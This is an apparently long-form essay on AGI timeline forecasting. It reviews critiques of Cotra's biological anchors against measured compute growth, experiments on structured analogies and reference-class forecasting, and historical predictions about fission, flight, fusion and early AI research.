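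Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the computation in all of evolution would very probably be enough to produce AGI, and computers are on course to provide that much this century, then AGI is likely this century, even if nobody can say when. Yudkowsky's complaint that the anchors are too high does little to weaken this argument, because an upper limit can exceed the amount actually needed and still be correct. The complaint does more to weaken the median estimate of 2052, which became the headline.

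Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra assumed too slow a rate of improvement in algorithms. He estimated that, at that rate, algorithms would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers could then have matched any AI system of 2021 by using the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much computation. He did not believe this, and later measurements support him on this point.

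### The growth rates in 2026

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the growth rates in Cotra's forecast with what Epoch AI has since measured. Her figures imply that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, with physical computation growing about 2.8-fold and algorithms becoming 1.3 times as efficient. Effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as physical computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, and physical computation accounts for the rest.

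Over six years, the computation needed for a given result falls to about a fifth if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, and to less than a seven-hundredth if it improves by a factor of 3 a year.

Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which found that the computation needed for the task halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but couldn't measure progress on a system that didn't exist yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy. Even if she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, total growth would have been only about 4.7-fold a year.

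At least two critics saw the weakness early. Astral Codex Ten credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with pointing out that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates. Cotra had spread her uncertainty about the requirement over more than ten orders of magnitude, but she allowed too little uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress, which mattered more.

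A simplified calculation shows why it mattered more. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10²³ operations and effective compute then grows at a constant rate. The table gives the year in which effective compute reaches each anchor's median.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
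| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. Using the wrong growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years and the evolution date by fifteen. Cotra's published median is later than most of the dates in the middle column, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial surge. The dates in the last column could also be too early, since companies can't increase spending at the recent rate for many more years without committing hundreds of billions of dollars to each generation of models.

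Astral Codex Ten also relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into the model that Davidson published in 2023. That model is based largely on the biological anchors and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. According to Alexander, the corrected growth rates bring its forecast of AGI to 2030, but faster growth alone only moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach a date of around 2030, Crox also needed to cut the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He made that cut because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research.

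About half of that shift therefore came from replacing a requirement based largely on biology with one based on what AI systems could do. That weakens Alexander's conclusion that the comparison was sound and only the growth rates were wrong. But Crox's 2.5 percent is a rough judgment, and he tried values from 1 to 10 percent, so his result doesn't prove that the biological requirement was too high.

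### Whether the anchors were sound

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the result. One critic replied that this is no reason to trust the middle. An economist might forecast growth of 2.5 percent while putting a tenth of the probability on the Second Coming and another tenth on aliens sharing their technology. Those extremes might cancel out too, but a finance minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. In the critic's view, anyone who includes the computation of nematodes is no longer addressing the question, and averaging several bad estimates doesn't produce a good one.

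This criticism of averaging is fair, but it is too harsh on the evolution anchor. Cotra gave that anchor a tenth of the weight, mainly to represent the possibility that training would take far more compute than current methods suggested. It would be a poor best guess but is a reasonable pessimistic case.

The same critic argued that reasoning models had changed how AI improves. These models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, so developers can get better results by using more computation for the answer as well as for training. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the last. The critic sees reasoning models as the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast. Astral Codex Ten treats them as a change in the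 trend too small to explain an error of twenty years. Another participant in the discussion added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can take this approach.

Part of this dispute is about how to classify reasoning. A forecaster can count it either as an improvement in algorithms, which the model included but underestimated, or as a new way to use computation, which the model left out. The forecast is wrong by the same amount either way. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge was the hard part to predict, although the shift he expected to an approach unlike today's neural networks has not happened.

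A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation, that perhaps social pressure had already determined what date would be respectable, and Cotra would have adjusted some other number if the one for algorithms had been higher. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because the image study was the only usable one at the time. She also knew of an earlier survey of six fields, but it suggested similar or slightly slower progress. The reader answered that Cotra must have had some freedom, because she changed several other parts of the model when she later brought her median forward to about 2040. Neither argument settles the matter. Forecasters can guard against this suspicion by fixing their inputs before they calculate a date.

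We know the growth rates were wrong because people have measured them. Nobody can yet check the anchors this way, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The corrected date is close to what many forecasters now expect, but this is weak support for the anchors, because those forecasters look at the same trends in computation and algorithms.

Later events can test the anchors' predictions, starting with the lowest, the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, was the first model in its data to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the fall in development costs, this would equal about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. Grok-3 therefore passed the lifetime anchor's median without transforming the world, which fits the 5 percent weight Cotra gave that anchor.

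The next anchor is the brain-sized network with a short horizon. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a system needs for each training example, not the length of the tasks it can do afterward. Astral Codex Ten considers this anchor already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI, but that argument is about task length. Language models learned mainly by predicting the next word, which is about as short a horizon as there is, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Developers also train them on longer tasks, which may explain some of this ability, but the evidence still favours the short horizon more than it counts against it. If effective compute keeps growing at the recent rate, it will reach this anchor's median estimate in about 2028.

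## What experiments show about forecasting by analogy

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but researchers have tested forecasting from similar cases on questions with known answers. These covered labour disputes, government schemes, a space mission, electronics sales, project costs and world politics. People who worked through past cases methodically usually forecast better than people who didn't, but the improvement ranged from large to almost nothing. Some of the experiments are also weaker than you would think from their headline figures.

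### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong published the first test of a procedure they call structured analogies in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They had found one earlier test of a similar idea, in which forecasts of two products' sales during promotions were no better than an expert buyer's. They suspected that people without a procedure find one analogy that supports their view and then stop looking. The 2004 working paper of the same title gives the example of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site only with the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

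In their procedure, an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target and lists its possible outcomes. Each expert then names as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the target, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also marks the listed outcome closest to what happened in each case. The administrator, not the expert, then makes the forecast, using the outcome marked for the highest-rated case.

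One test question was how a hostile bid for a telecoms company would end. An expert listed three analogies: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The highest-rated analogy, the bank takeover, had gone through at about the price first offered, so that outcome became the forecast for the telecoms bid.

Green and Armstrong recruited specialists in conflict and forecasting, mostly through email lists, to make forecasts about eight real conflicts, which they disguised where experts might have recognised them. They asked some specialists to forecast however they liked and others to use analogies. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

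| Conflict | Chance | Unaided | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists' sit-in for state support | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Sports players' demand for 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
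| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Two countries' dispute over river water | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Experts who used structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, although more than half of their forecasts were still wrong.

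Forecasts were right 38 percent of the time when the expert offered one case and 56 percent when the expert offered two or more. Direct experience of a case, either the expert's own or that of someone close to them, also seemed to help. When experts had at least two cases and direct experience of the most similar one, 60 percent of forecasts were right. That figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. General experience did not help, as experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

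The comparison between 32 and 46 percent is also imperfect, because Green and Armstrong did not assign all the experts at random and counted experts as "unaided" if they were supposed to use analogies but couldn't think of any. Those experts supplied 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts, including every one for the telecoms bid and the water dispute. For those two conflicts, the table therefore compares experts who could think of a similar case with experts who could not, so any difference in accuracy may reflect what they knew more than the method they used.

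A fairer comparison leaves out those two conflicts and groups the experts by the instructions they received. Experts told to use analogies, including those who couldn't think of any, were right about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for experts who weren't told to use them. This reduces the advantage from 14 points to 11.

Leaving the last step to the administrator also seems to have been wise. After listing their cases, the experts made their own forecasts, and 42 percent of these were right. In the 22 instances where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, only a quarter of the forecasts were right, whereas the administrator's rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

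### Two policy schemes and a space mission

In later tests, analogies alone improved forecasts less. For *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts five questions about two schemes that a European government had introduced. One scheme gave students up to €400 toward a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The questions included what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop and how many weeks it would take for half of them to join.

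Twenty experts made forecasts without help. Another twenty listed and rated analogies, then made their own forecasts instead of having an administrator derive them by a rule. Ten took part in a Delphi survey, in which participants forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. The last five met in a restaurant, where a facilitator had them share their analogies and agree on a forecast.

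The average error was 95 percent of the true figure without help, 87 percent with analogies, 69 percent in the Delphi survey and 43 percent in the discussion group. The error was about 8 percent lower with analogies than without help, but it was higher on two of the five questions. In the abstract of the published version, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2015) reported a gain from analogies of only 5.1 percent.

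Averaging the errors in the researchers' own figures separately for experts with lower and higher expertise suggests that analogies help less as expertise rises. The researchers conclude that analogies help more.

| | Lower expertise | Higher expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 125% (11 people) | 59% (9 people) |
| With analogies | 86% (12 people) | 89% (8 people) |

Less expert forecasters were more accurate with analogies than without them, while more expert forecasters were less accurate. Nearly all of the improvement in the first column comes from one question, about how many weeks it would take for half the students to join the laptop scheme. The answer was three and a half. The less expert forecasters were off by an average of twelve weeks without help and five with analogies. With so few people in each group, a couple of wild guesses can produce differences of this size, so the table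 is poor evidence that analogies harm experts and equally poor evidence that they help.

The discussion group's result is more impressive, but all five members had high expertise. Their average error before they talked was already about 64 percent, much lower than that of the twenty unaided experts. Discussion reduced it to 43 percent, but this was only one group answering five questions.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tested similar methods on a project closer to a large research goal. They gave business students a disguised description of a European mission to another planet and asked how many of its five scientific aims it would achieve. The students chose among five bands, from 0–20 percent to 81–100 percent, so a random guess had a one in five chance of being correct. Without help, 22.6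 percent of students chose the correct band, compared with 27.3 percent of those using analogies and 57.1 percent of the discussion groups.

The apparent gain from analogies could just mean that fewer students came to the second session, since twelve correct answers would be 22.6 percent of 53 students but 27.3 percent of 44. The groups' score matches four correct answers out of seven. The same students also worked on the question three times within about a week, first for five minutes, then for fifteen, and finally in a long meeting with laptops and an internet connection. By then they had had far more time to think and could look up the mission, which had already taken place.

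The evidence that discussion improves forecasts is mixed. In the conflict experiment, experts who consulted others were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who worked alone.

*Golden Rule of Forecasting*, a 2014 review of forecasting research by Armstrong, Green and Graefe, reports that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 48 percent over five comparisons. On the same measure, the full set of forecasts in the conflict experiment shows a reduction of 21 percent. A forecaster who adopts the method should probably expect a reduction closer to 21 percent, because Armstrong and Green invented the method and the later tests of analogies alone found less benefit.

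### One close case or several

Executives often rely on very few cases. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major film studio usually forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested whether so few cases are enough. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class worked better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In a second study, combining a reference class with judgments of how similar each case was predicted film revenues better than regression models, which estimate revenue from a film's measurable features.

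McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise at a private-equity firm that shows how considering a wider set of cases can change a forecast. A group first traced an investment's path step by step and expected a return of about 50 percent. When they compared it with similar investments, they saw that their figure was more than double what those had returned. The exercise revealed the group's optimism, but we can't tell which forecast was better without knowing the investment's eventual return.

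Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran the most detailed test of how many cases to use and how to choose them. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, they used the histories of 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, to forecast sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones.

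They described each product's history with the Bass model, a standard formula for how a new product spreads:

new buyers in a year = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × number who have not bought yet

Here p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative and q how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. If p is 0.02, q is 0.4 and the market is 10 million people, 200,000 people buy in the first year. Once half the market owns the product, sales rise to (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 5 million, or 1.1 million a year. To forecast a new product's sales, Goodwin and colleagues borrowed p and q from older products. They compared several ways of choosing the older products, and measured each year's error as a percentage of the new product's average annual sales.

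| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product chosen at random | 69% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 products | 53% |
| Regression on the products' features | 54% |
| The best single product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

Choosing the most similar product was no better than choosing one at random, as the small difference could easily be chance. This was so even though the researchers had compared the products on thirteen features, including portability, use and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy one. The last row shows that there was usually a fairly good match among the 23, but the researchers had no way of recognising it beforehand.

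Averaging over several products did help. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six, and a few products picked at random did about as well as a few chosen carefully. Industry was not much of a guide either. The researchers examined published figures for 54 products, from farm machinery to medical equipment, and found that p and q differed as much within industries as between them.

The errors stayed near 50 percent partly because products launched after 1995 had a higher q, so they caught on faster than the older ones had. The researchers suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and others credit rapidly falling prices. A forecaster in 1995 who had studied all 23 histories closely could still have underestimated how fast sales would grow. A real forecast would also have had larger errors, because the researchers used later sales to estimate the size of each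 market.

The conflict experiment seems to contradict the advice to average. Forecasts based on the single most similar case were correct 46 percent of the time, compared with 39 or 40 percent for four rules that used all the experts' cases. One likely reason is that averaging numerical forecasts partly cancels errors in opposite directions, while outcomes such as a strike and a settlement can't be averaged. The experts in the conflict study also judged similarity from what they knew of each case, which may work better than a checklist of features. Those who thought of several cases did best even though the administrator used only one, perhaps because they had more to choose from or knew more.

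### Costs and durations of real projects

Planners have used reference classes on real projects since the early 2000s. Flyvbjerg writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005, based on a study of how inaccurate demand forecasts for public works had been. That study gave planners good reason to distrust the usual forecasts, but showing that reference classes do better requires a direct comparison.

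Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, made that comparison with data from real projects. The other methods included Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the project plan many times with randomly varied costs and durations, and earned value management, in which a manager compares the work completed so far with the plan and projects the difference forward. They found that reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

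This is the best independent support for Flyvbjerg's method, but the result depends on having suitable projects to compare. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers about what makes two projects similar, settled on six properties, and tested the method on 52 real projects. Their need for interviews suggests that similarity is not obvious even in ordinary project management, where people have finished thousands of comparable jobs. Vanhoucke worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

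A simpler experiment suggests that people need to apply past cases as well as remember them. Green and Armstrong describe a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, who asked 123 people to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic, but those who recalled similar situations were less so, especially if they also described how those situations related to the assignment. People who recalled past cases were twice as likely to finish before the date they had predicted.

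All this work on projects uses past cases to correct an existing estimate, as when rail planners add the usual overrun to a budget. Correcting an AGI forecast this way would require a record of how far earlier estimates of AI's arrival had missed, which histories of flight or fusion don't provide. Dividing the years a physics project took by the years its planners expected might be a substitute, but only if AI forecasters and physicists are equally optimistic.

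### Training people to use comparison classes

The largest trial was part of the forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world events (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The team scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so confident mistakes received the worst scores.

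The team gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of training. It taught them to use comparison classes and base rates, average several opinions, use statistical models and avoid common biases. The trained volunteers were more accurate in all four years. Some of the gain arose because they made more forecasts on each question, but the training also seems to have helped directly.

The volunteers learned all of this at the same time, so the trial cannot show how much comparison classes contributed. To find out, the team asked trained forecasters, when they explained a forecast, to label the principles they had used. They did so for 69 percent of their explanations. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy.

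That link is encouraging, but it doesn't show that using comparison classes makes forecasts more accurate. Better forecasters may be more likely to look for comparison classes, and people may use them mainly on questions where good ones are easy to find. The labels also record what forecasters believed they were doing, which may differ from what they did. A fairer test would teach one group to use comparison classes and another group all the other techniques.

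Kokotajlo also cites an earlier, smaller tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003. Simple formulas, including some that just continued the recent trend in each case, beat every group of human experts. In 2019 Kokotajlo took this as strong evidence for the outside view, the term he later wanted to drop because it covers too many methods. The success of the trend formulas is evidence for extending a measured series, but not for comparing AI with the atomic bomb.

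### From these tests to AGI

The forecasters in these experiments probably had an easier task than someone forecasting AGI. The tournament questions closed within a year, and Kokotajlo notes that political events are much harder to predict five or ten years ahead. The conflict experts chose from a list of three to six outcomes, one of which was roughly right. An AGI forecaster has to choose among all future dates and the possibility that it never arrives, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

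Structured analogies did best when experts had direct experience of the closest case, a condition that is also nearly impossible to meet for AGI. Hardly anyone who forecasts AGI worked on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They know these cases from books, and the conflict experts who similarly relied on other people's accounts were right 37 percent of the time. The administrator's rule would also be sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If an expert rated the atomic bomb 6 for similarity and fusion power 5, the forecast would be success within a few years. Swapping the two ratings would change the forecast to a wait of more than seventy years with no foreseeable end.

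The most important thing to know is therefore how quickly accuracy declines as the cases become less alike, and these experiments provide little evidence about that. In the study of policy schemes, as one would expect, experts whose analogies were rated highly similar made smaller errors than those whose analogies were rated moderately similar. But the experts were all comparing one government scheme with another, and AGI differs from an aeroplane far more than those schemes differ from each other.

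The space mission is the closest to AGI in subject because it was a large and unusual scientific project. But it was a single case, and the forecasters were students predicting how well a finished spacecraft would perform.

The electronics study is a better guide. It covered technologies that were new at the time, followed some of them for as long as fourteen years, and took p and q only from products launched earlier. It also included a change in the speed of progress that could not be seen in the older cases, and many people suspect the same of AI. Its results favour averaging several comparison cases over searching for the one most like AGI, but they also suggest that the average can still be badly wrong if new technologies now develop faster than old ones did. Even so, Goodwin and colleagues had the sales histories of 23 older products, although some covered as little as five years, and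 they forecast sales only after each new product's launch, so they never had to predict whether or when somebody would invent it.

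## Checking old comparisons against what happened

In those experiments, researchers chose questions that already had answers. History is a messier test, but its questions are more like those about AGI. Physicists and engineers made forecasts about fission, flight and fusion, and since 1955 people have judged the difficulty of AI by comparing it with other problems. Enough time has passed to tell whether many of those claims were right.

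### Nuclear fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Nine years later, on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. Writers who warn against trusting experts about AI often use this story.

How wrong Rutherford was depends on which report of his speech one reads. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote him in *Nuclear Fission* as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. The Times report, reproduced by Today in Science History, doesn't include that qualification. In a 1939 biography, he adds that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. He could have said all of this in one speech. He was right about the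 means and knowledge available at the time but wrong about the prospects for commercial use.

Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind. Two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than the nuclei released. In January 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons were extraordinarily good at transforming nuclei and might open new possibilities if someone could produce them using little energy. Nobody had yet found a reaction that supplied its own neutrons.

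Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had already imagined a nuclear chain reaction. In 1933, after reading about the speech in a newspaper, he was crossing a London street when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could keep a reaction going. He applied for a patent the next spring, then spent years on the wrong elements. He first suspected beryllium, because physicists had published an incorrect mass for helium, and later indium. Although he had foreseen the mechanism, he gave up on 21 December 1938 and asked the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear evidence of fission. Szilard cancelled his request five weeks later.

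Badash and colleagues collected four decades of opinions on atomic energy, and the experts disagreed. Albert Einstein was dismissive in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical use seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly harness the atom, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction started by neutrons would be enough if it released further neutrons, which was correct. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected success, but only after people had travelled to the Moon, which happened 27 years after the first reactor.

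Some of the pessimists reasoned from what they saw in nature. Rutherford reassured a friend that if atoms could disintegrate in a dangerous way, it would already have happened on so old a planet. In 1939 Otto Frisch, who helped to explain fission and named it, argued that it must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction, because uranium deposits still existed. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago.

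Fermi gave his much-quoted estimate in early February 1939. Szilard had proposed, through their Columbia University colleague Isidor Rabi, that physicists keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When asked why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split and could sustain a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him for a number, he said ten percent. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and Fermi soon found them too.

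We know about this exchange from Szilard, who recalled it some twenty years later, and retellings have since changed it. In Szilard's version, Fermi said "Nuts!" about keeping chain reactions secret. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says it when Rabi asks whether chain reactions are real. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from 80,000 Hours, repeats the "remote possibility" but leaves out the ten percent.

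Once physicists had confirmed fission, their forecasts about a bomb were little better. In April 1939 Bohr argued that nobody could build one, because separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would take the entire efforts of a country. He was roughly right about the effort, but the United States made that effort. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, also thought a bomb was impossible. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 generally assumed that the next generation would build any such weapon, but it took only six years. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, changed his mind faster. When he first heard about fission, he "proved" that it could not happen. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs.

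### Powered flight

In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright supposedly told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Wilbur himself reported the remark in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, when it made a good story. Elsewhere he recalled saying that flight would not happen in their lifetime. In Orville's version, which a biographer published, the figure was a thousand years. Wilbur is discouraged after a poor season of gliding in all three accounts, but his prediction is different in each. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested wing shapes, which suggests that the discouragement passed quickly.

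Forecasts that people published at the time are better evidence. Two from shortly before the Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903 are comparisons of the kind people now make about AI. On 9 October that year, a New York Times editorial argued that if birds had needed thousands of years to evolve wings, mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a flying machine. Two weeks later, the astronomer Simon Newcomb asked in a magazine whether flight, like squaring the circle, might be a problem that people can never solve.

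Comparing flight to squaring the circle was misleading because mathematicians had proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. No such proof existed for flight, and birds were evidence that it was possible. The editorial treated engineers as if they had to search as slowly and blindly as evolution, and the same mistake can make people overestimate the difficulty of AI.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, made a good forecast in 1891. He concluded from his measurements of lift and drag that engines were already powerful enough for flight. He was right about the engines, although his own piloted machine crashed. He had measured the quantity he thought was holding engineers back, rather than arguing from a similarity between two problems as Newcomb had.

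### What the famous mistakes prove

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the examples of Wright, Fermi and Rutherford to argue that technologies often look decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who will build them. In his view, "fifty years" usually means that the speaker can't see how to do it. That feeling is the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two, so the forecast is weak evidence of when it will arrive. He accepts that such forecasts are sometimes right, but thinks confident forecasts of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

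In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord draws a milder conclusion from the same stories. He writes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but that such dismissals have been wrong too often for us to bet our lives on them.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with much of this but thinks the stories are weaker evidence than they appear. Rutherford's remark helped to prompt the idea that proved it wrong, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds. One historian has suggested that Rutherford may have deliberately played down the possibility of a weapon. Fermi's ten percent may have been a good estimate, since events with a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten. Wright's remark was private, and he may have misremembered it, exaggerated it or never meant it as a forecast.

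Readers of the post easily answered some of these points. If experts' dismissals provoke people into proving them wrong, that is another reason not to rely on those dismissals. An expert who privately puts the chance at ten percent but publicly calls it "remote" misleads people as much as one who is wrong. Ord mentions most of the complications in his footnotes, so the disagreement is partly about what belongs in the main text.

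Aird's objection about selection is harder to answer. Ord and Yudkowsky were looking for mistakes, or already knew of some, and they chose the same few. If eminent scientists had made a thousand confident statements about future technology in the twentieth century and 99 percent were correct, an essayist would still have ten wrong ones to choose from. An essayist is therefore almost as likely to find three or four mistakes if experts are usually right as if they are usually wrong.

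One reader replied that we can learn more from hand-picked cases when they come from a small set. If flight and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important technologies, at least 2 percent of such technologies surprised almost everyone. This is a fair lower bound, and it may be enough to justify concern about a danger as serious as the one Ord describes, but forecasters can't use it to work out how often experts are wrong.

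Yudkowsky's test of AI researchers fits his claim about short horizons rather well. At a conference, he asked a panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One panellist named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that uses ambiguous pronouns. The forecast held for two years, but by the end of 2019 a program had reached 90 percent.

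### Fusion power

Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had helped split lithium in Rutherford's laboratory, announced that a British machine called Zeta had produced fusion. He said he was 90 percent certain, and he predicted commercial fusion power in twenty years. He had to withdraw the claim within months because the neutrons his team had detected came from another process.

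A forecast of fusion power within twenty years must have looked cautious. Fission had gone from the first bomb to the first power station connected to a grid in nine years, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But a fission reactor runs at temperatures that steel can withstand, while fusion plasma is far too hot for any material. A schedule based on fission therefore left out the hardest part of the work, which was containing the plasma.

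A US government plan from 1976 was more careful, with several dates for a demonstration reactor, each based on a different budget. The planners thought the reactor could run by 1990 with the greatest useful effort, or by 2005 with moderate growth in spending. If spending stayed the same, they expected that it would never run. Spending soon fell below even that level, so the pessimistic forecast has been right so far. The other forecasts remain untested because the government never funded the budgets they assumed. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it did not provide the money.

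Cockcroft's date for commercial fusion power passed 48 years ago, and in late 2026 there is still no fusion power plant. The National Ignition Facility in California reached an important milestone in December 2022, when it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, is due to begin experiments in 2039 with the fuel a power plant would use, under a schedule its managers revised in 2024. Several private companies have promised electricity sooner.

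Forecasts for fusion were too optimistic, the opposite of the error made about flight and fission. Someone who had learned from Rutherford's mistake not to dismiss an active new field of physics would have wrongly believed Cockcroft.

### AI as a summer project, as alchemy and as physics

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop at Dartmouth for ten people. They listed problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and said a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these by working together for a summer. Their proposal, the field's founding document, is often wrongly cited as a claim that ten people could solve AI in a summer.

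Even that was too optimistic. Participants came and went, and the most impressive program discussed, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, came from earlier work. McCarthy wrote fifty years later that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. The comparison with an ordinary research project was wrong about the schedule, but the organisers never forecast human-level AI by September 1956.

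The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known skeptical comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the RAND Corporation published in 1965. He pointed out that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had begun with quick successes and then slowed down. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had mistaken early results for progress toward making gold. Dreyfus thought people depend on a sense of context and relevance that researchers could not write down as rules for a digital computer.

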